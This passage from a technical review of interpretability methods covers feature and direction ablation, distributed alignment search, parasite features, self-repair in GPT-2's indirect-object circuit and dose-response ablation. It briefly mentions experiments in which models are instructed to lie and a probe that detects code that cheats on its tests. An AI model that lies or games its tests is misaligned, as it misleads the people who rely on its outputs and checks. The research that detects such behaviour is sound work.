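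The number of features counted as responsible for an answer depends on the order in which they are removed and on whether the set includes features of both signs. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27 per cent of answers, more than removing the whole truth direction, w. This is possible because subtracting a feature removes its entire contribution to the residual stream, including the parts at right angles to w.

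### The disagreement with Li

Li found that the effect of a conclusion was spread over some 10 to 30 features, while Tiwari and colleagues found that 16 features were enough to match the truth direction. Li compared features with the full change between two runs, whereas Tiwari and colleagues compared them with a single direction. The results look less contradictory when both are compared with a single direction. In Li's experiment, three features had a larger effect than the difference-of-means direction (0.30 against 0.22), so by this standard the effect of the conclusion is concentrated in fewer features than the effect of truth.

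The experiments also differ in nearly everything else.

| | Li | Tiwari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Derive an action from a role and a rule | Answer "True" or "False" about a fact, with an instruction to lie |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct |
| Site | An aggregator token before the end, layer 14 of 32 | The last token of the prompt, layer 20 of 42 |
| Intervention | Set features to their level under the opposite conclusion | Remove features |
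| Measure | Recovery of the logit difference | Share of answers that flip |

The effect of a change could depend heavily on which token is changed. Other tokens hold the same conclusion as an aggregator token, which limits the effect of any change there. The model produces its answer at the last token, so fewer alternative routes remain, although heads after layer 20 can still fetch information from earlier tokens.

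Removing a feature, which sets its activation to 0, also differs from clamping it to its level for the opposite class, unless that level is 0. If a feature has an activation of 10 for true statements and 6 for false ones, removing it puts the activation far below both levels.

The measures can't be converted into each other either, because the share of flips depends on how far each answer's M is from zero, but recovery does not. Clamping the 16 features to their levels for the opposite answer and reporting the change in M would put both experiments on the same scale. The tasks would still differ, and recalling a fact may involve fewer features than combining a rule with a role.

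### Removing directions instead of units

The contrast between units and directions is more extreme in a small language model (125 million parameters) from *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026). Oskin replaced a quarter of each MLP block with units that compute explicit logic. Each unit takes two inputs, A and B, between 0 and 1, and computes either "A and B" as A × B or "A and not B" as A × (1 − B). A few of these units are easy to interpret, such as one in the first layer that separates frequent function words and punctuation from content words.

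Removing that unit changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats (the unit for loss measured with natural logarithms). But when Oskin projected the corresponding direction out of the layer's output, the loss rose 148 times as much as it did for a random direction. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, the factor was 228. Oskin explains that training spreads each feature over many units, and that only removing the direction affects all of them. Oskin recommends ablating directions because single-unit tests systematically understate a feature's importance in a redundant network.

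The ratios can be large even when the effect is modest, because removing a random direction from a wide activation often has very little effect. Removing the function-word direction did only 1.6 times as much damage at function words as elsewhere, which suggests that other information lies along the same direction. Removing a direction can therefore overstate the importance of one concept, just as removing a unit can understate it.

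A direction has the advantage of not depending on an autoencoder. This mattered when Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on Qwen3-8B with a probe for code that cheats on its tests. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's score, and the remaining 74 per cent was in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 features changed 33 per cent of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but only 2 per cent on the real activations. No set of features could have replaced that direction, because the autoencoder's dictionary lacked most of it.

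### When top-ranked and random features do equally well

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found no small group of important features in a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states rather than writing out its reasoning. Linear probes detected whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule with about 88 per cent accuracy, but projecting out the probes' directions did no more damage than projecting out random ones.

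They then trained autoencoders on the model's states and zeroed either the 50 features with the largest activations or 50 random ones. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Task and measure | Top 50 | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles), correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Sudoku, model retrained with gradients through the update steps | −29.64 | −29.63 |

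The original training method sends gradients only through the final updates, which might have prevented compact features from forming. The last row shows results for a model trained without this restriction. It was much more sensitive to the intervention, but the choice of features still made no difference.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is distributed across the states. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because they ranked the features by activation size alone and did not consider the features' decoder directions. They list ranking by estimated effect as future work.

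The autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a simpler explanation for the equal results. The intervention encodes the state, sets 50 features to zero and passes on the decoded version, so every run with features removed also includes this error. The baseline run has neither the removal nor the error. If the error causes most of the damage, removing any 50 features would produce about the same drop, which would fit the observed drops of 29.64 and 29.63 points. A run that uses the reconstruction with no features removed would separate the two effects.

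### Causal dimensionality

The number of features that matter also depends on the size of the dictionary. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared seven autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. For each one, they counted the features that fire on more than one token in 10,000 (representational capacity) and the features whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a fixed threshold (causal capacity).

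| | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that fire | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Features above the effect threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

They explain the gap with a property of the layer that doesn't depend on any autoencoder. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of all output logits with respect to the residual stream. The average of JᵀJ over many inputs has eigenvalues that measure how strongly the output responds to movement along different directions. If p_i is the share of the i-th eigenvalue in their sum, the causal dimensionality is

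κ = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If ten directions have equal influence and the others have none, κ is 10. It can't exceed the width of the stream, 2,304 in this model, however many features the dictionary has. A larger dictionary can therefore keep adding features that fire, but the number of directions along which they can affect the output is limited.

The measured gap is less reliable than the two ratios suggest. The causal count fell from 328 to 171 at 65,536 features before rising to 1,427. From that low, it grew by a factor of 8.3 while the dictionary grew by a factor of 16. With a threshold ten times lower, causal capacity grew by a factor of 21, faster than representational capacity. Sarkar and Deka report that the result failed their preregistered threshold test because growth was below a factor of 10 at only three of five thresholds, and the test required four.

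They also report 328 causal features for Gemma-2-9B. The counts match because they set each model's threshold so that 2 per cent of 16,384 features would pass.

The estimate of κ for ordinary text is about 1,990, or 86 per cent of the stream's width, though the 95 per cent bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130. It covers everything the layer contributes to predicting varied text, so it is consistent with a single decision depending on a few directions. The feature count doesn't identify those directions. In a synthetic test with 50 known causal directions, the autoencoders recovered none of them in 24 runs.

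### Learning a subspace by intervention

The directions discussed so far came from labels or a dictionary. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for a direction or subspace that produces a chosen effect. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe the method as a test of whether a model implements a proposed algorithm. In the shop example, the algorithm might compute an intermediate variable, "may cancel", and use it to choose the action.

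The researcher takes pairs of prompts, each with a base ("shipped") and a source ("pending"). DAS rotates the activations of both, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back and runs the rest of the model. For k = 1, this is Li's patch with a learned direction v in place of the difference of means. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the patched model gives the output that the algorithm predicts, here "cancel". A variant called boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to replace.

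The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted output. A middling score can mean that the patch works on some kinds of input and not on others. Li, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(a and b) or c" and found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of 0.78. Patching it worked mainly for inputs on which "a and b" was false. On those inputs the answer equals c, so a subspace that holds only c gives the same results as one that holds the answer.

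### The dormant-pathway objection

DAS optimises for an effect, so it may produce that effect in a way the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with two directions at right angles. The activation differs between the two prompts along the disconnected direction, but no later component responds to it. The activation is the same for both prompts along the dormant direction, but later components would respond if it changed. Intervening along a direction halfway between them uses the difference in the disconnected part to change the dormant part, which changes the output.

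In a simple example, an activation with two coordinates is (4, 0) for "pending" and (−4, 0) for "shipped", and later layers respond only to the second coordinate. Copying the whole "pending" activation into the "shipped" run has no effect, because the second coordinate is 0 in both. Patching only along v = (1, 1)/√2 changes the second coordinate from 0 to 4. The difference between the activations is (8, 0), and its projection onto v is 8/√2, so the patch adds (8/√2)v = (4, 4) to the "shipped" activation, giving (0, 4).

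This problem can easily arise in MLP blocks, because a block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on GPT-2's task of choosing who receives an object. They found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported this one. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

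They acknowledge that the layer may instead contain two opposing signals that normally cancel, and that patching one of them reveals it. They find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for such findings, which they see as facts about distributed representations. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect the next component, so a faithful direction may well include some of that variation.

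Wu and colleagues' main argument concerns the test for an illusion, which splits v into a part that doesn't affect the next component and a remainder v_r. If patching along v_r has a much smaller effect than patching along v, the test flags a possible illusion. They apply it to a network with three hidden units that take the values (x, 0, x) and have output weights (0, 2, 1). The output, x, comes entirely from the third unit, so (0, 0, 1) is a sound direction. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along this direction gives 5, but patching along its remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8. The test therefore wrongly flags the direction as a possible illusion.

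But this depends on leaving the remainder at its original length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and they expect this to make the apparent illusion larger. In their example, however, rescaling removes it. The rescaled remainder is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output rises by 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, to the correct value of 5. Rescaling also gives the correct output whenever v points along the actual difference between the two activations. The rescaled test accepts the sound direction and still rejects the dormant-pathway example, whose remainder doesn't differ between the prompts.

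Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments. In the MLP layers, the patches produced the predicted name in only 0 to 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 performs the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time. They take this to mean that the experiments failed to find any relevant structure, and report accuracies around 85 per cent in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues measured the change in logit difference, which can be large even when the model still chooses the same name. Their experiment can therefore show that patching a suspicious direction shifts the logits, but it is weak evidence that DAS finds convincing false mechanisms in practice.

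A direction found without optimising for the answer is much less likely to act through a dormant pathway. The difference of means has no component along a dormant direction, because the average activation there is the same in both groups. It may include disconnected variation, but that only weakens its effect. Li's recovery of 0.22 is therefore unlikely to come from such a pathway.

### Parasite features

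Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that the problem is wider and can occur even when accuracy is high. In their account, the direction that separates the prompts may hold real information that the model uses for something else, and the direction that changes the output may be active in normal use. The error is to combine these two directions, and they call the result a parasite feature.

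They demonstrated it with a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A learned alignment in Pythia-1B made the subject's gender control the verb's number, although the model never connects the two this way.

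For this, Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map than DAS normally does. It rotates the activation and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates. This matters because a rotation alone has to read and write along the same direction. If the prompts differ by D along a direction a only, and moving the activation along a perpendicular direction b changes the output, a patch that uses only a rotation can move the activation along b by at most D/2. A general linear map can read along a and write along a + cb, which moves the activation along b by cD, and c can be as large as necessary.

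They prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the prompts, another controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. The two directions need not be related. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The second case looks like a real discovery. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 into the tens column, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If Llama-3.1-8B stores this as a variable, copying the "no carry" value from the second problem into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. A single direction from ordinary DAS couldn't do this consistently, but the more flexible map could.

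To see why, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the learned plane and recorded the model's answers. The carry and no-carry prompts differed along one diagonal, in a region where the answer did not change. Moving activations along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, as expected if the model uses the direction.

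Removing the whole plane lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1. The learned direction was enough to control the answer, even though the plane was hardly necessary for addition. Sutter and colleagues note that this isn't conclusive by itself, because other components might have compensated. Together with the map of the plane, though, it makes a parasite feature the more likely explanation. Sutter and colleagues also used the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as part of addition.

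### When one direction is too few

The carry case also shows that the failure of a single direction is hard to interpret. The model may store the variable in several directions or in a nonlinear form, or it may not use the variable at all. Success with a more flexible map does not establish which explanation is right, because the map's extra freedom also makes parasite features easier to find.

Some variables need more than one direction. If the shop's agent can cancel, deny or escalate, a single direction can only place these three conclusions in an order. If "escalate" lies between the other two, moving from "cancel" to "deny" means passing through it. When the average activations for the three conclusions form a triangle, reproducing all the differences between them requires two directions.

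A yes-or-no conclusion has only one difference of means, which may not capture its full effect. The difference can point one way for a verified administrator and another way for a suspended user, and the average over both then captures only what they share. Li's direction had 39 per cent of the whole token's effect on Llama-3.1-8B and 16 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, so much of the effect lay elsewhere in the activation. A researcher could compute the difference separately for each role and wording, patch the subspace that these differences span, and test it on new scenarios. If patching two or three directions recovered close to the whole token's effect, the conclusion would occupy a low-rank subspace. If recovery kept rising slowly as more directions were added, the effect would be spread across too many directions for a short list to replace the full activation.

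## Ablation of redundant attention heads and neurons

Removing an attention head or an MLP neuron can understate its role, much as removing a single feature can, because later components then receive a different residual stream and may change their output. If that change favours the original answer, it preserves some of the behaviour, an effect researchers call self-repair.

### The indirect-object circuit

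The best-known case is a task on which Munigety and Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small. The model has to complete prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model finds this answer. Early heads detect the repeated name, and others pass this information to the last token. There, three heads called name movers attend to the other name and copy it into the output.

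When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the model could still do the task, and they found eight backup heads that contributed more than before. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the backups together reduced the lead by 1.9 times the sum of the reductions from removing each head alone.

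Each head's direct contribution to the lead shows where the compensation came from.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

Ablation removed 2.52 logits of direct support for the lead, and the remaining heads restored 2.28. The documented backup heads supplied 1.11 of this. Slightly more than half, 1.17, came from other heads, including two negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the right name.

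*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises the work that followed. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that layers of the 7-billion-parameter model Chinchilla compensate for each other, and named this the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues found that one of the negative heads in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the head therefore suppresses "Mary" less.

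In 2024, Rushing and Nanda identified two more causes of self-repair. The model's final normalisation step rescales the residual stream, so removing a large vector from it can magnify the effect of everything that remains. Some late neurons normally erase part of an earlier head's output, and they erase less once that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

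### Finding backups by removing two things

Gong and colleagues looked for a way to find backups that nobody has documented yet. The researcher first chooses a set S of components, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method then compares the effect of removing u while S is present with the effect of removing u after S is gone. If z stands for the model's logits and the subscript lists what is missing, then

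δ_u = z − z_u

δ_u|S = z_S − z_S,u

score of u = size(δ_u|S) − size(δ_u)

The size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each item's probability under the intact model and averaged over prompts. It is zero if all logits shift by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The calculation doesn't require the right answer. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores about zero, while a backup head scores high.

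Suppose that heads s and u form an OR gate, and that removing both costs 4 logits. The part of the joint effect that the single effects don't explain is their interaction:

I_s,u = δ_s,u − δ_s − δ_u = 4 − 0 − 0 = 4

Larger groups have interactions too, each defined as what remains of the group's joint effect after subtracting the interactions of all its smaller subgroups. The effect of removing a set is therefore the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, where a single head's interaction is just its own effect. Since δ_u|S is the effect of removing S and u together minus the effect of removing S, every subset that doesn't contain u cancels, which leaves

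δ_u|S = δ_u + (pairs of u with one head of S) + (triples of u with two heads of S) + …

Each candidate head forms three pairs, three triples and one group of four with the three name movers. The method measures the sum of all seven interactions without measuring any of them separately. For the 141 candidate heads, this takes 283 passes, not counting the pass through the intact model, while measuring only the pairs would take 567. But interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so a head whose effect changes little may still interact with S.

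### What the intact model cannot reveal

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to any test that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. They construct a model with the output

z = z_base + (q + (1 − q) b) w

where w is the push towards the right name, and q is 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they are not. The backup has activation b, which is normally 1. A second head, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant.

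When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b, which is (1 − q)w, is zero. The same holds for n, so any score based only on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it must give both heads the same value. When q is 0, the bracket equals b. Removing the backup then removes the whole push towards the right name, while removing n still does nothing.

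The proof covers only perfectly dormant backups and scores based on one head at a time. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found signs of the backups in the intact model. They ranked heads by how closely their activity varied with that of the name movers, and this ranking separated the documented backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.93. Ranking heads by their attention from the last token to the correct name gave 0.96, but this measure requires already knowing what a name mover does.

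### How well the method works

With zero ablation, their own score separated the eight documented backup heads from the other 133 candidates with an AUC of 0.941. The best per-head score from the intact model, which uses gradients to estimate each head's effect, reached 0.665, and removing heads one at a time reached 0.603. With mean ablation, their score reached 0.974 and single removal reached 0.753.

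Most of the gain comes from comparing the two conditions rather than from how the effect is measured. The gradient method reached an AUC of 0.938 when Gong and colleagues took the difference between its results before and after removing the name movers. The choice of S, the set of heads removed, also matters. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in the effect of removing them. With these as S, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so disturbing the model by a similar amount isn't enough.

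Only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups, so the ranking is less accurate at the top than its AUC suggests. The other four may still contribute to the repair, because the documented set may be incomplete. The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues assembled a reference set of five dormant heads using only measurements of the intact model. On this set, their score had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removal.

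They then tested whether the selected heads' response preserves the answer. After removing the name movers, they held eight heads at their outputs from the intact model so that these heads could not respond to the removal. This lowered the correct name's lead by a further 0.57 logits for the documented backups, 0.90 for the top eight by their score and 0.27 for random heads. The test shows that the response matters, but a larger drop does not mean a better choice of backups. Freezing the eight heads whose activity varied most closely with that of the name movers lowered the lead by 1.97 logits.

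The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In eight models other than GPT-2, Gong and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. When they added heads chosen by their score to an incomplete circuit, this always helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models. Across twelve tests of four mechanisms, the rank correlation between a head's score and how much it contributed to the repair averaged 0.12.

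### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that certain later units always counteract the signal from an important component. In their account, removing that signal also removes the units' counteracting effect, which looks like compensation, so self-repair doesn't require anything to switch on.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states of the component. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the component's signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the claimed fact. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then

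m = (a + a′) / 2

Δ = a′ − a

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) Δ

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation from the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them and carries no information about which of the two the model is reading. Any fixed replacement value v also corresponds to a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. Zero ablation doesn't remove the signal on either statement. On the true statement, it gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, twice the normal signal for "false".

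Replacing the activation with its mean over a balanced set of prompts gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for pairs whose two activations are close together, because Δ is then small. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, it reached a magnitude of 5.1.

### The verdict neurons

To find the components that carry the verdict, they searched the models' weights for units that raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity, then tested which of these units reliably supported the right answer on both kinds of statement. They found one such neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. The gap in the table is the logit difference between "True" and "False" on true statements minus the same difference on false ones.

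| Model | Neurons | Gap, intact | Gap after swapping them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

These percentages are about twice the average recovery, which is 0.26 to 0.28, because the swap moves the outputs for the true and false statements towards each other and both movements shrink the gap. Exchanging the two outputs completely would make the gap negative and count as a reduction of 200 per cent. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the average answers to both kinds of statement were still correct after the swap.

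Even so, a recovery of 0.26 from a single neuron is far more than Li found for the feature that best detected a conclusion. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed these neurons because they separated true from false statements more sharply than any others, then found them again independently by scanning the weights. A very good detector can therefore also have a strong causal effect, at least when the model judges a familiar fact and doesn't have to combine a rule with a status.

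### The dose law

With the verdict neurons held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what each later unit contributes. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, taken from a run with the matching dose, and recorded how much of the right answer's lead this removed. A positive contribution E supports the right answer, and a negative one opposes it. For doses between 1 and −1, they found that approximately

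E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the verdict neurons, and γ is the strength of the unit's coupling to them. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

Suppose a unit has own = 0 and γ = −1. It contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 once the signal is gone. Anyone who compares only these two states will conclude that the unit repaired 1 logit of the damage, although its response to the signal was linear throughout. At λ = −1 it contributes +1, because the verdict neurons now favour the wrong answer and the unit still opposes them. A neuron in Gemma that promotes the word "wrong" behaves much like this. Its contribution, summed over the two kinds of statement, is −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 after the full swap.

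The verdict neurons could influence 81 of the units that Ahmad and colleagues had selected, and 68 of these had a slope that was reliably different from zero. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about the rest of the model, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected only units that write words related to truth.

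The size of the slope γ can be partly predicted from the weights, but its sign can only be found by intervention. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well a verdict neuron's output vector aligns with the weights through which a later unit takes input from the residual stream. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ was 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model.

The formula is only approximate, so calling it a "law" overstates its accuracy. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance in contributions at ½ and −½. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error there, so the true response is slightly curved. For most units, the line also fails beyond a full swap because the response levels off.

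A counterweight can still support the right answer. One of the units in Mistral has own = 0.30 and γ = −0.08, so it contributes 0.22 toward the right answer in the intact model and 0.30 when the verdict neurons carry no signal. One could equally call it a backup that is already partly active.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the formula on the indirect-object circuit. They varied the signal in two of the three name movers, using 300 pairs of prompts with the names exchanged. They then measured ten heads in later layers. Seven had a roughly linear response with a reliable slope, and all seven slopes were negative.

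The head that suppresses the predicted word had the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by a documented backup at −0.13. The suppressing head accounts for about two thirds of the summed slopes of all ten heads. This fits the measurements of Gong and colleagues, in which more than half of the regained support came from heads outside the backup set. A good part of the self-repair in this circuit therefore probably comes from existing suppression ending, even if the documented backups work differently.

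The backups don't seem to switch on suddenly, either. Gong and colleagues also weakened the three name movers in steps of 25 per cent and measured the extra loss from removing a backup at each step. It rose almost evenly:

| Name movers weakened by | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss from removing a backup (logits) | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The dose formula predicts this result, but the result is an average over heads and prompts. The average could rise smoothly even if each head switched on abruptly, at a level that differed between prompts.

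A completely dormant backup can follow the dose formula exactly. For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 logit when the signal is gone. The backup that Gong and colleagues built for their proof would also follow the formula if q could take values between 0 and 1, because the term (1 − q)b rises linearly as q falls. Finding a unit that has no effect until the main component is gone is therefore not enough to refute Ahmad and colleagues' account.

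They say their claim would be refuted by a unit that has almost no coupling to the main component in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. As the dose falls from 1, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out such units in other settings.

Gong and colleagues present head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small as a clear example of a dormant backup, since its direct contribution grew from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 for the same head, which they could not distinguish from zero. The results don't yet contradict each other, because Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover unchanged and exchanged the names' signals instead of removing them. They also found reliable slopes for all ten heads when they used different reference values. Weakening all three name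 movers together in small steps and recording this head's contribution on each prompt separately could settle the question.

Counterweights alone probably don't explain why clamping Li's best detector had no effect. If they respond in proportion to the signal, they should weaken any change along that signal by about the same factor, whether it comes from one feature or three. Yet Li's top three features recovered 0.30.

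### Two sets of heads for the same effect

So far, the question has been which components belong to a known circuit. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested whether two search methods find the same circuit in Mamba, a family of language models without attention. A Mamba model carries a compressed state from token to token, and a gate controls how strongly each token overwrites it. In Mamba-2, the channels are grouped into heads, and all channels in a head share one gate.

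The gates respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. Jiang and Zhang selected one set of heads whose gates responded specifically to the opening marker (the specialists) and another whose gates had the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set contained 254 heads, and only 13 were in both. They then silenced each set and measured how much more the prediction loss rose than when they silenced random heads. A negative number means that silencing random heads raised the loss more. The last two columns leave out the shared heads.

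| Model and predicted tokens | Specialists | Most active heads | Specialists only | Most active heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In the larger model, silencing the specialist heads and silencing the most active heads have comparable effects. In the smaller model, silencing the most active heads does four to five times as much damage as silencing the specialists. When the heads shared by the two sets are excluded, both remaining sets do more damage than random heads in only one of the four tests, newlines in the larger model. At the start of a text in that model, the effect of the most active heads depends on the 13 that they share with the specialists. But in every test, at least one of the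 remaining sets has an effect, so the shared heads don't fully explain the results.

Silencing either of these sets does a lot of harm, so both probably contain necessary parts of a larger mechanism. If one were a backup for the other, silencing only one should do little harm. An ablation can show that a set of heads is necessary without showing that it is the only such set or that it contains the whole mechanism.

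Jiang and Zhang found important heads by selecting specialists based on variation in the gate, but this variation accounted for little of the heads' effect. Changing the part of the gate that depends on the input altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

The specialist heads matter for more than boundary tokens. In a test with 1,024 tokens of context, the larger model retrieved a hidden fact in all 30 trials before Jiang and Zhang silenced the specialists and in none afterward. Silencing the same number of other heads with strong gate activation did not impair retrieval. Two sets of heads with similar effects on prediction loss may therefore differ in their effects on another task.

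Jiang and Zhang did not see the same pattern in the older Mamba-1, where every channel has its own gate, or in four transformers from the Pythia family. They suspect that sharing a gate makes each Mamba-2 head handle several kinds of boundary, so that overlapping sets of heads do the same work. The models also differ in head size and training data, so the cause remains uncertain. For models with shared gates, Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting a second set of heads with another method, then ablating the heads unique to each set. This took them only two additional ablation runs.

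## Comparing components that write information with components that read it

If Li's summary, "distributed write, concentrated read", held generally, a researcher who wanted to change an answer could ignore the many components that store a conclusion and look for the few that retrieve it. But interpretability researchers use "read" and "write" in three ways, and the summary could be true for only some of them.

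| What is compared | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the text | Heads at the token that stores the conclusion | Heads at the token where the model answers |
| Parts of an autoencoder feature | The decoder direction, which the feature adds to the stream | The encoder, which determines when the feature fires |
| Sides of a weight matrix | The directions of its output | The directions of its input to which it responds |

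In Li's phrase, a head at an aggregator token counts as a writer, and a head at the last token as a reader, only because of their places in the chain. In terms of weights, every attention head both reads and writes, because it takes values from other tokens and adds an output to its own token. To test the claim on features, we have to reword it, because each feature has exactly one encoder direction and one decoder direction. The question becomes whether fewer components respond to a feature than help to activate it.

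The idea that storing and retrieving are separate steps is older than Li's work. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found that early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the stream at the subject's last token, and that attention heads in later layers extract the fact needed to complete the prompt at its final position. They didn't establish how many components each step needs.

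### Why patching one position on each side is unfair

Information that affects the next word must reach the last token position by the last layer, but a stored conclusion can be spread over many tokens.

Suppose the shop's agent stores "may cancel" at ten punctuation marks. The same three heads write it at each mark, and three other heads read it at the last token, getting a tenth of the effect from each mark. Patching the three writers at one mark gives a recovery of 0.1, while patching the three readers gives 1.0. Patching the writers at all ten marks would also give 1.0, so the recoveries differ because writing is spread over more tokens, not more heads.

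One correction is to divide by what the chosen positions can contribute:

share(k) = recovery from the best k heads / recovery from all heads at the same positions

In the example, this share is 1 for both groups. For Li's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest available figure is the recovery from the token's whole stream, about 0.57. The writing heads recovered 0.28, about half of that, compared with 0.78 for the reading heads at the last token, so the gap between the two groups is smaller but still there.

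Readers have another advantage in this comparison because they act later, so a large effect may come mostly from passing on what earlier components computed. A researcher can test the connection between writers and readers by patching the writers and letting only the readers receive the change.

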